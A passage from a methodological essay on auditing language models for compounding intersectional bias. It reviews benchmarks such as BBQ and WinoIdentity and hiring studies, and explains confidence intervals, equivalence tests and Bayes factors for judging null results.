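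In one example, new members of a book club meet its two organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and the question is who was forgetful. The question is ambiguous because the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or an equivalent phrase. A longer version disambiguates the question by adding that the 78-year-old greeted everyone eagerly while the 22-year-old held back, unable to remember some names. The correct answer is then the 22-year-old. Each passage also comes with the opposite question, here who was not forgetful. If a model names the older person in reply to both questions, it has a general tendency to pick older people rather than a stereotype about memory.

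To calculate a bias score, Parrish and colleagues set aside the "unknown" answers and find the share of the rest that fit the stereotype. The score is twice that share minus one. It runs from −100% if none of these answers fit the stereotype to 100% if all of them do, and is zero if half do. For ambiguous questions, they multiply the score by the model's error rate, because a model that rarely guesses does less harm. For example, if a model guesses on 40% of ambiguous questions and 75% of its guesses fit the stereotype, its score is 50% × 0.4, or 20%.

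The models tested are now very old. The most accurate, UnifiedQA, answered about 78% of all questions correctly. When it got an ambiguous question wrong, its answer fitted the stereotype about 77% of the time.

### BBQ's combined groups

Almost half of BBQ's questions concern combined groups, with 15,960 on race and gender and 11,160 on race and social class. But each subset comes from only 25 templates, so it contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

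Parrish and colleagues tested whether language models show bias against combinations of identities, such as race and gender. To test the stereotype that Black women are angry, for example, a model would have to choose between a Black woman and a Black man in one question, a Black woman and a white woman in another, and a Black woman and a white man in a third. They expected a model with a combined bias to favour the stereotyped answer in all three comparisons. The bias scores were mostly close to zero and inconsistent, so the researchers could not conclude that the models responded to more than one aspect of a person's identity. They suggest that the two people in each question may have been too similar.

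Positive scores in all three comparisons would not have shown an interaction anyway. A model that associated anger with Black people, and separately with women, would also pick the Black woman each time. However, the three comparisons together contain enough information to estimate the interaction. Let BW, BM, WW and WM stand for how strongly a model associates the trait with Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If each bias score measures the difference between two of these associations, then

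(BW − BM) + (BW − WW) − (BW − WM) = BW − BM − WW + WM

The right-hand side is the interaction. Parrish and colleagues published UnifiedQA's scores for each group but did not calculate the interaction. The next table applies the formula to the scores for the ambiguous questions on race and gender.

| Group in the stereotype | Other person differs in gender | Other person differs in race | Other person differs in both | Estimated interaction |
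|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −20.5 | +6.2 | −14.3 | 0.0 |
| White women | −35.8 | +7.1 | −27.2 | −1.5 |
| Hispanic women | −14.8 | −3.1 | −13.4 | −4.5 |
| Native American women | −9.2 | −9.6 | −20.0 | +1.2 |
| Asian women | +14.6 | −0.9 | +17.6 | −3.9 |
| Middle Eastern women | +22.6 | +14.6 | +27.3 | +9.9 |
| Black men | −1.7 | −0.2 | +4.8 | −6.7 |
| Asian men | +34.3 | +2.4 | +29.2 | +7.5 |
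| Middle Eastern men | +6.4 | +3.2 | +5.1 | +4.5 |

A positive interaction means that UnifiedQA associated the stereotype with the combined group more strongly than the separate effects of race and gender predict. For Black women, the interaction is zero. The largest positive interactions are for Middle Eastern women and Asian men, whom Parrish and colleagues named as possible targets of a combined bias. But each group's scores come from only a few templates and have no published margins of error. Bias scores are also bounded and depend on the error rate, so they may not add perfectly even when the underlying associations do. At most, the table shows that UnifiedQA's stereotypes about race and gender were roughly additive.

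UnifiedQA's scores on ambiguous questions about race and class were positive in all three comparisons for poorer Black and Hispanic people, and highest when the other person differed in both race and class. Separate stereotypes about race and class would produce the same pattern if their effects added together.

### Six newer models

Boufaied and colleagues gave these two subsets to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and a small version of Llama 3. They used only questions in which the two people differed in both attributes, which left 5,232 questions on race and gender and 2,880 on race and class.

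All the models except Llama 3 now answer most ambiguous questions correctly. Their accuracy was 99 to 100% on race and gender and 82 to 91% on race and class, compared with 24% and 46% for Llama 3. A model with 99% accuracy on the 2,616 ambiguous questions about race and gender made only about 26 errors, spread over many combinations of race and gender, which leaves little to analyse.

The bias scores for ambiguous questions were also close to zero, at most 5%, but the guesses that models did make could still be biased. Gemma 3 scored 5% on race and class with an error rate of 18%. Dividing the score by the error rate gives about 28%, which means roughly 64% of its guesses fitted the stereotype.

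Asking each question repeatedly uncovers more errors. Boufaied and colleagues asked each model 448 of the questions, 20 times each. Of these questions, 112 were ambiguous and had a negative slant, such as asking who stole something. Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer at least once to all 112, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12, Gemma 3 to 11, Gemini 2.0 Flash to 9, GPT-4o to 5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. Claude gave at least one stereotyped answer to 5 of the 112 ambiguous questions without a negative slant.

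When the passage contained the answer, the published results for the two subsets point in opposite directions.

| Accuracy (%) | Race and class: answer fits stereotype | Race and class: answer contradicts it | Race and gender: answer fits stereotype | Race and gender: answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 72 | 61 | 74 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 | 76 | 58 | 83 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 67 | 91 | 98 |
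| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 66 | 93 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 67 | 92 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 | 67 | 90 | 97 |

On questions that combined race and class, all six models were 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype. On questions that combined race and gender, five of the six were 4 to 11 points more accurate when the answer contradicted the stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that the effect of stereotypes depends on which attributes a test combines.

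However, the race and gender figures look wrong. For all six models, the accuracy in the last column is identical to the published bias score, from 57 for Llama 3 to 99 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are different quantities, so one set may have been copied from the other by mistake. The bias scores are also implausibly high. In BBQ, the correct answer to a disambiguated question fits the stereotype half the time. If the selected questions keep that balance, a model with 92% accuracy can have a bias score of at most 16%, because most of its answers are correct. The reversal therefore needs confirmation. The race and class figures don't have this problem, although Boufaied and colleagues ran no significance tests on either subset.

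Neither result measures compounding. Boufaied and colleagues kept only pairs of people who differ in both attributes, which discarded two of the three comparisons needed to estimate an interaction. A model that associates theft with taxi drivers but has no racial stereotype could do worse on the same questions about a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist.

### Confidence in resolving pronouns

A model that always answers correctly may still assign higher confidence to its answers about some groups than others. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* with the WinoIdentity benchmark. It builds on the older WinoBias test, in which a model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. For example, a physician sees a nurse and calls "her" to perform CPR, and the model has to complete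 a sentence stating who "her" is.

Khan and colleagues added descriptions such as "young", "Muslim" or "transgender" to 1,575 of these sentences. The 25 descriptions cover age, race, religion and seven other attributes. Combined with masculine and feminine pronouns, they give 50 groups, which Khan and colleagues call bias patterns. A description could apply to the person the pronoun refers to, to the other person, or to both, in which case the two people had contrasting descriptions. Counting the versions with no description, this makes 245,700 prompts (1,575 × 2 × 26 × 3).

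Khan and colleagues measure a model's confidence as the probability it gives to the correct occupation minus the probability it gives to the other one. For each attribute, they average this over the sentences for each combined group and subtract the lowest average from the highest. They tested five open models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The differences reached 40 percentage points and exceeded 20 points for seven of the ten attributes. Models were least confident about groups with two disadvantages in jobs that went against the stereotype, such as transgender women in occupations historically dominated by men.

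These differences do not isolate an interaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "neurodivergent nurse" is a less familiar phrase than "disabled nurse" and lowers confidence by 0.20 whichever pronoun follows.

| Average confidence | Masculine pronoun | Feminine pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Neurodivergent | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Neurodivergent women have the lowest average, 0.30 below the highest. Yet the interaction, (0.40 − 0.50) − (0.60 − 0.70), is zero. Unfamiliar wording accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 difference and gender for the other 0.10.

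Khan and colleagues found strong signs that wording affects the models' confidence, which fell even when they added descriptions of privileged groups, such as "White" or "cisgender", that writers usually leave unstated. They take this as evidence that the models rely more on memorised patterns than on reasoning. Their way of measuring confidence could also contribute to the drop. After a sentence about a young nurse, a model might reasonably continue "the pronoun refers to the" with "young nurse". Any probability it gives to "young" as the next word is unavailable for "nurse", so measured confidence falls even when the model identifies the right person.

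WinoIdentity contains the prompts needed for a better test. An auditor could calculate how much "old" changes confidence with a feminine pronoun, subtract how much it changes confidence with a masculine one, do the same for "young", and compare the two results. This would remove any effect of the wording that is the same for both pronouns. Wording that is more unusual for women than for men, given the occupation, would still be a problem.

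*HInter* (2025) tests 18 models for changes in their answers instead of their confidence. In one test, GPT-3.5 classifies a film review as positive or negative. The paper looks for answers that change when two identity words change together but not when either changes alone. As explained earlier, such changes don't prove an interaction.

### Explanations for science students

Longer answers give a model more ways to treat people differently. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B explain mathematics and science problems to students from different backgrounds.

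Each prompt described a student in India or the United States. The Indian profiles specified caste, income, gender, disability, location, type of college, school board and whether the student had been taught in English. The American profiles replaced caste with race, left out school board and language of instruction, and added type of school. The researchers used 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles and 100 of the 4,860 possible American ones.

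In one task, the model chose among five explanations of increasing difficulty. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers scored it with three readability formulas, which use features such as sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade needed to understand a text. The prompts contained no information about the students' marks, so the models could only be inferring ability from background. A higher grade level does not make an explanation better, and Gupta and colleagues do not say which level would help students most.

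Income had a significant effect in all four models. On questions from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade level 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones, a gap of 0.43. The corresponding gap for American students was 0.61. Students with disabilities also usually got simpler explanations, though GPT-OSS 20B gave Indian students with disabilities more complex ones. Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions.

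The largest gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles was 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the effects "compound non-additively", because the combined gaps are larger than any single attribute predicts. But additive effects would also produce combined gaps larger than any single one, since five separate gaps of half a grade level would add up to 2.5. The most extreme profiles out of 100 will also differ partly by chance.

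A comparison of income and college together provides better evidence. Explanations averaged grade 11.26 for high-income students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges, and grade 10.11 for low-income students at state government colleges, a gap of 1.15. For GPT-4o-mini on the entrance exam questions, the income gap of 0.43 has an effect size of 0.21, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 grade levels. The effect size for an IIT compared with a state college is 0.17, or about 0.35 grade levels using that standard deviation. The separate gaps add up to about 0.8, so the combined gap is larger than their sum if all these figures come from the same explanations.

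This result is still only suggestive. If the sample spread incomes evenly across colleges, the more privileged group had about ten profiles and the less privileged group about nine. The groups may also have differed by chance in disability, language or location, all of which affected the explanations.

Gupta and colleagues also report the effect of disability within each caste category, which comes closest to a direct test of an interaction.

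| Official caste category | Simplification for students with disabilities (grade levels) |
|---|---|
| General | 0.74 |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 |

The effect was 0.32 grade levels larger for Scheduled Tribes than for the General category, which suggests compounding. But it was 0.20 smaller for Scheduled Castes, another disadvantaged group. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences between castes. If half the students in each category had disabilities and all explanations were independent, the difference of 0.32 would have a standard error of about 0.18 and a p-value of about 0.08. Reusing the same profiles would make the true standard error larger, while reusing the same questions could make it smaller.

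Two other analyses provide little further evidence of an interaction. In one, Gupta and colleagues added attributes to the profiles step by step, and the variance in the grade levels of GPT-4o-mini's explanations rose from 3.77 to 5.31. Variance would also rise if the attributes' effects simply added up, though probably by much less. A gap of half a grade level between two equally large groups adds only about 0.06. The rest of the increase must have another cause, but that could be the longer descriptions rather than the combinations of identities.

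The other analysis uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that produced it. Disability, income and college had the largest shares. But each feature's share includes part of any interaction with other features, so a large share for disability doesn't show whether its effect depends on income.

Matched profiles that describe the same student as rich or poor, and as attending an IIT or a state college, would give a direct estimate. With fifty questions, this would take only 200 explanations for each background.

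### Age and religion

Most of the evidence on combined groups concerns race and gender. The tests that include age often lack one of the conditions needed to test for an interaction.

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni (2025), in *Neutral Is Not Unbiased*, wrote 100 short stories in which two people with gender-neutral names share everyday tasks. They then made versions in which one person was a woman and the other a man, and versions in which one was also younger than the other. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered open questions about each story, such as why the two people had divided their roles that way and which Hollywood actors might play them.

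Two reviewers rated the answers for 20 of the stories on 34 items, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the average bias rating was than for the neutral stories.

| Change in bias rating | Gender stated | Gender and age stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Reviewer 2 | +0.13 | +0.30 | +0.17 |

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni conclude that combining the cues intensifies disparities. But no story stated only age. If age alone would have raised the ratings by the same amounts, the effects of age and gender merely add up. The two reviewers also agreed on the direction of a change only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

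The ratings can't show how the models treat older women either, because they measure an answer's overall bias without identifying which person it disadvantages, and the rated stories always paired a younger woman with an older man. A test of compounding would need stories about older and younger people of both genders, with a separate rating for each person.

Some of the evidence on religion is even older than BBQ. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) measured the emotional tone of text that GPT-2-era models wrote about people of different genders, religions and disability statuses. Biases on single attributes contributed to the results for combined groups, with exceptions. The paper concludes that combined bias "cannot be easily estimated from single-category bias", which is a reason to test combined groups directly. However, models have changed so much since then that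 the specific results are weak evidence about current ones.

More recent benchmarks cover further combinations. According to Boufaied and colleagues, BharatBBQ adds new combined groups to the BBQ format and reports results for five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It uses accuracy and bias scores, so testing for an interaction would again require matched comparisons. WinoIdentity combines gender with age and gender with religion, but not age with religion.

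### Which pairs have tests of interaction

Gender, race, age and religion form six pairs. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Pair | Evidence on an interaction |
|---|---|
| Gender and race | Direct tests in several audits, including *STAR*, *Fairness Is Not Enough*, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi |
| Gender and age | Direct test by Rahul and colleagues |
| Gender and religion | Direct test by Rahul and colleagues |
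| Age and religion | Direct test by Rahul and colleagues |
| Race and age | No clear estimate, though Tamkin and colleagues' dataset would allow one |
| Race and religion | No clear estimate |

The evidence on three of the six pairs therefore comes from a single study. Rahul and colleagues' results for fictional Indian people may not hold for larger models, other countries, or decisions about jobs and loans. The study also examined attributes only two at a time, so it does not show whether a model treats older Muslim women differently from what the three pairs would predict.

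## What a null result on compounding does and does not establish

A reader who sees "no significant compounding" in an audit may conclude that disparities do not compound. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The test would probably have detected compounding large enough to matter.
2. The measure responds to compounding.
3. Opposite effects did not cancel out when the auditor averaged the results.
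4. The groups, tasks and models in the test represent the ones of concern.

If any premise is false, disparities may compound despite the null result. Veldanda's comparison of 35 combined-group gaps with 365 single-axis gaps is a good case for checking the premises. Veldanda called the null result "itself informative" but warned that the sample was too small to detect modest compounding.

### What the data rule out

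The minimum detectable effect helps an auditor plan a test. Afterward, a confidence interval is more useful because it shows which sizes of compounding are compatible with the data.

The difference between Veldanda's average gaps for combined groups and for single axes has a standard error of 0.177 standard deviations, so its 95% interval is plus or minus 0.35 standard deviations. For explanation length, where the standard deviation is about 65 words, that is plus or minus 23 words. If the observed difference were zero, as it roughly is for most of the eight measures, the average gap for combined groups could be anywhere from 7 to 53 words, compared with about 30 for single axes. The data would rule out a doubling of the gap but not a 75% increase.

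The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent. If gaps from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the interval is about 1.7 times as wide, or 39 words each way. A doubling would then be compatible with the data. The next table gives the margin of error for every measure as a percentage of its average gap.

| Measure | Average gap | Margin, independent pairs | Margin, correlation of 0.5 |
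|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 29.9 | ±76% | ±131% |
| Number of reasons | 3.74 | ±45% | ±78% |
| Emotional tone | 0.364 | ±51% | ±89% |
| Hedging | 0.0096 | ±43% | ±74% |
| Reading level (grades) | 2.03 | ±41% | ±70% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.045 | ±59% | ±102% |
| Professional terms | 0.011 | ±45% | ±78% |
| Change when the decision is reversed | 0.126 | ±61% | ±105% |

On most measures, the null result is therefore evidence against a doubling of the average gap. But these intervals are too wide to support Veldanda's conclusion that gaps for combined groups are "comparable in magnitude" to single-axis gaps. The warning about modest effects is correct but too mild, since the test could also have missed increases of 40 to 75%.

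All eight p-values were above 0.8 after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but this is less reassuring than it looks. The correction multiplies the smallest of the eight by 8, the second smallest by 4, and so on, so the smallest could have been only slightly above 0.1 before correction.

Veldanda was more careful with the positive result on religion than with the null result for combined groups. Religion had the largest effect sizes of any axis, but Veldanda called this finding preliminary because it came from only eight templates, one more than the combined-group comparison used.

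Another result in the same paper shows how large a nonsignificant difference can be. When Veldanda instructed Qwen3 to ignore personal characteristics, the average gap in explanation length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words. The paper reports this increase as not statistically significant, but the test could detect only reductions.

### Power calculated after the result

Some researchers defend a null result by calculating the test's power afterwards, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains that this adds nothing, because power calculated this way depends only on the p-value and the significance level.

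| p-value | Power calculated from the observed effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 6% |

Every null result will therefore seem to come from a test with less than about 50% power, however much data the auditor collected. The calculation also leads to a paradox. Suppose two tests of the same size give p-values of 0.20 and 0.80. The calculation gives the first test higher power, so a reader who trusts null results more when power is high would trust that one more, although its data fit the assumption of no effect less well.

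Calculating power for an effect chosen independently of the result, such as a doubling of the gap, avoids this problem.

### Whether the measure responds to compounding

Collecting more data does not fix a measure that barely changes when disparities compound. In an earlier example, two equal disparities that added together raised the average absolute gap by only about 12%. An auditor with thousands of pairs could therefore rule out a 15% increase in the average absolute gap without ruling out additive compounding.

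Veldanda also concluded that disparities extend "robustly" to combined groups, because all eight average gaps were significantly above zero. But these were absolute gaps, which can't be negative, so their averages would be significantly above zero in almost any audit.

Signed gaps are a better measure, but Veldanda's sample is too small for them as well. Explanations for people in combined groups were on average 3.5 words longer than those for the comparison groups. Veldanda's published figures imply that the signed gaps in length had a standard deviation of about 72 words, so the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 20 words shorter to 27 words longer. When gender and race were tested separately, women's explanations were 17.3 words longer than men's, and those for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for white people. If these effects add, a woman from a racial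 minority should get an explanation about 15 words longer than a white man's, but the interval includes both 15 and zero.

An auditor can test whether a measure detects compounding by planting a known amount of it, as Rahul and colleagues did in artificial data. An auditor could also instruct a model to treat one combined group worse and then run the whole audit on its responses. This would test the prompts and the scoring of the text as well as the statistics. If the audit missed the planted effect, a null result on the same model without the instruction would be little evidence that compounding is absent.

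### When opposite effects cancel

An average effect can be precisely estimated at zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, is a recent example involving gender and occupation. It grew out of a trial registered by Elass (2024) in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with each job seeker's gender assigned at random. That is an average of 60 résumés per model in each occupation.

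Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. They also rated the candidates and suggested salaries. Women and men received almost the same ratings on average across all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%.

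These differences had two sources. The models rated the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The models had also written the résumés differently, more often describing women as friendly and willing to help colleagues. A separate program could identify the intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references.

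In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggested that this cancellation explains why earlier studies disagreed. A study's average depends on which occupations it includes. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs across six occupational categories. Changing the candidate's gender raised the scores of women's CVs for truck-driving jobs and of men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching.

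Neither result concerns a combined group such as Black women, but an interaction between race and gender could cancel across scenarios in the same way. Suppose an auditor measures that interaction in 100 scenarios and gets an average of zero with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The standard error is 0.64, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +1.3, a precise null result for the average. By repeating requests, the auditor finds that random variation in the responses would by itself produce a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the true interaction is therefore about 41 − 25 = 16, which means it varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 points. If it is normally distributed, Black women fare at least 4 points worse than the separate gaps predict in about one scenario in six.

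Results can also cancel when averaged across models. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had interactions of −10.2 and +5.0 points on the same résumé, for an average of −2.6.

### A hiring algorithm that passed in aggregate

Averaging also hides disparities in records of real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a classifier for each job either recommended them or did not. These classifiers are not language models, so the results are relevant here only as an example of the averaging problem.

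Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, well above the 80% level below which US regulators usually become concerned. Bommasani and colleagues also checked each position separately. They counted adverse impact where a group's rate was below 80% of the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced.

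Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, explains the difference with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the actual data, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation. Only 0.5% of positions adversely affected white applicants, so positions with large gaps against Black applicants were mostly averaged with positions with smaller gaps.

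Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors measure it for each position, and note that the guidance for New York City's Local Law 144 does not address this distinction. Their analysis covers only race. Testing for compounding would require dividing each position's applicants by gender too, which would leave too few applicants in many groups.

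An auditor of a language model has an easier option, which is to fill in the same scenarios for all four groups and estimate how much the interaction varies from one scenario to the next, as in the example with 100 scenarios. This doesn't require testing each scenario separately. If the interaction varies a lot, the auditor can check whether it follows a pattern, such as changing with the share of women in the occupation, and test that pattern on new scenarios.

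### Whether the test represents the cases of concern

A confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty, not the possibility that the auditor tested the wrong groups or tasks. Of Veldanda's seven combined-group templates, all in English, two are about hiring, two about medicine, two about law and one about credit. The prompts also stated the decision, so the models only had to explain it. A model could explain decisions about Black women and white men equally well while making worse decisions about Black women.

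An audit can also miss a disparity if it leaves out a relevant attribute, such as age. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary people and then rated the résumés. It gave the highest ratings to older men, even when their résumés started from the same information as women's. An audit of race and gender in which every applicant was 35 would not have found this. The ratings alone don't show an interaction, because older men would also come first if ChatGPT had separate preferences for men and for older people.

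Results for one model may not apply to its successors. In the callback tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants and most later models favoured Black applicants. If a gap on a single axis can reverse between models, a null result on the interaction between axes may not hold for later models either.

Results can also depend on how the prompt signals gender. According to Antipov, when *Automating inequality?* used a name instead of stating gender, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with a large gender pay gap, but GPT-5.4 suggested higher ones. A null result obtained with names may therefore not hold for applications that state the person's gender.

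### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect, and the auditor looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes the effect is at least as large as a margin, so the auditor needs evidence that it is smaller.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, the first tests whether the interaction is above −2 and the second tests whether it is below +2. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the auditor can conclude that the interaction is smaller than 2 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on one side.

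The next table applies both kinds of test to four invented estimates of an interaction, with a margin of 2 points.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Smaller than the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.3 to +0.3 | No | Yes | No interaction large enough to matter |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | −1.7 to −0.7 | Yes | Yes | A real but small interaction |
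| −0.5 | 2.0 | −3.8 to +2.8 | No | Not shown | Too little data |
| −5.0 | 1.0 | −6.6 to −3.4 | Yes | No | An interaction larger than the margin |

An auditor who ran only a significance test would report "no significant compounding" for both estimates of −0.5, even though one provides good evidence that any interaction is small and the other provides almost none.

Suppose Veldanda had wanted to show that the average gaps for combined groups and single axes differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, or about 13 words. If the true difference is zero, the number of independent pairs needed in each set for 80% power is

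n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 430

The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance of failure for each of the two tests, so both succeed 80% of the time.

| Margin (standard deviations) | Margin in words | Independent pairs needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1,710 |
| 0.046 | 3 | 8,200 |

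The last row corresponds to a 10% change in the average gap. The auditor also needs more pairs if the true difference is small but not zero. If it is 0.1 standard deviations and the margin is 0.2, the auditor needs about 1,240 pairs in each set. Correlation between pairs increases the number further. With five models per template and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 1,290 actual pairs, from 258 templates, to match 430 independent pairs.

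With 35 combined-group pairs, Veldanda could not have passed this test whatever the result. Its 90% interval extends 0.29 standard deviations each way, and even unlimited single-axis pairs would reduce that only to 0.28, which is still beyond the margin. Dividing the 400 pairs equally between the two sets would have made passing possible, but with only a 28% chance.

An equivalence test on absolute gaps still has the weaknesses of absolute gaps, so an auditor should apply it to the signed interaction. In the example with 100 scenarios, the interaction had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. To show that the average interaction is within 1 point of zero, the auditor would need about 350 scenarios, each filled in for all four groups, or 1,400 responses. For a margin of 2 points, about 88 scenarios would be enough.

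Some existing data would support a precise test. The interaction between race and gender in GPT-3.5's callbacks has a standard error of about 0.21 percentage points, as estimated earlier from the published intervals. If there is no interaction, a test on those data has an 80% chance of showing that any interaction is smaller than 0.63 percentage points. The result would apply only to the average over these job advertisements.

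### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no difference means the data were three times as probable if the difference is zero as under the alternative. By a common convention, values between 1 and 3 are weak evidence and values between 3 and 10 are moderate.

To calculate a Bayes factor, the auditor has to specify how large the difference would probably be if there is one. For Veldanda's comparison, suppose that the true difference, if there is one, follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *t*. If the observed difference is zero and its standard error is *e*, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is √(1 + t²/e²).

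| Expected size of true differences, *t* | Bayes factor, independent pairs | Bayes factor, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 standard deviation | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The same data are weak evidence against small differences and moderate evidence against large ones, which agrees with the confidence interval. An auditor who expected very large compounding could report a Bayes factor of 5.7 without learning much about compounding of a realistic size. To interpret a Bayes factor, a reader needs to know which alternative the auditor compared with zero.

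Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can favour the hypothesis of no effect. But it compares that hypothesis with one particular alternative and doesn't show that the effect is below a given size. An equivalence test is a more direct way to decide whether compounding is too small to matter, and a non-statistician can dispute its margin more easily than a Bayes factor's prior distribution.

### Who should set the margin

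A margin of 0.2 standard deviations is a convention for planning studies and has no connection with harm. In *Automating inequality?*, women's ratings were only about 2.7% lower in the most male-dominated occupations, but in a simulation of hiring, that difference made women 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. A margin for hiring should therefore be stated as a difference in the chance of selection, even if the auditor measures scores.

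The number of people affected also depends on how widely employers use a model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics were recommended for none of them, more than expected by chance. An applicant at a small disadvantage with one employer can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers use the same vendor. A regulator could reasonably set a stricter margin for a model that screens applicants for hundreds of employers than for one used by a single firm.

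A developer that wants its model to pass has reason to prefer a wide margin, while a critic who expects compounding may want one too narrow for any affordable test to meet. It would be better for a regulator to set the margin, after consulting people in the groups concerned and specialists in the decision, such as doctors for medical triage. Otherwise, the auditor should publish the margin and the reasons for it before collecting data. Registering a study doesn't ensure this. For example, Elass registered a plan for 45,000 CVs, but the public entry gives no minimum detectable effect.

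The 80% rule is a poor substitute for a margin because it is meant to identify disparities that deserve investigation and does not address interactions. A tool that selected 50% of one group and 41% of another would satisfy it.

Another possible standard is Rahul and colleagues' baseline, the interaction between two attributes that they did not expect to interact. Comparing an interaction with this baseline helps show whether it is unusual or something that any two edits to a prompt might produce, but an interaction no larger than the baseline can still deprive people of jobs.

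### What a precise null result supports

If an auditor shows that an interaction is small, adding the single-axis gaps gives a good estimate of the combined gap. In the loan example, white men averaged 80 points, white women 76 and Black men 74. With no interaction, the gaps of 4 and 6 points would add up to 10, and Black women would average 70. If the interaction is smaller than 1 point in either direction, their average must be between 69 and 71, plus or minus the uncertainty in the other three averages. The auditor can then use data on the other three groups to estimate how the model treats Black women. This is most useful for groups that are hard to represent in a test.

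The prediction is less precise for three axes. The average for older Muslim women depends on three separate gaps, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Even if an auditor has shown that each of the four interactions is smaller than 1 point, the prediction could be wrong by up to 4 points. Most tests of compounding examine only pairs of axes, so they don't show how large the three-way interaction could be.

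A null result applies only to the outcome scale used in the test. Effects that are additive in a model's scores may still interact in its approval decisions if the model applies a cutoff to those scores.

### What remains even with no interaction

A precise null result on the interaction is compatible with additive compounding. In the loan example, Black women are still 10 points behind white men, and a bank that required at least 72 points would reject the average Black woman but approve the average member of every other group.

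Additive gaps can also escape a single-axis audit. Suppose a tool selects applicants at the following rates, and the four groups are equally large.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 42.5% | 46.25% |
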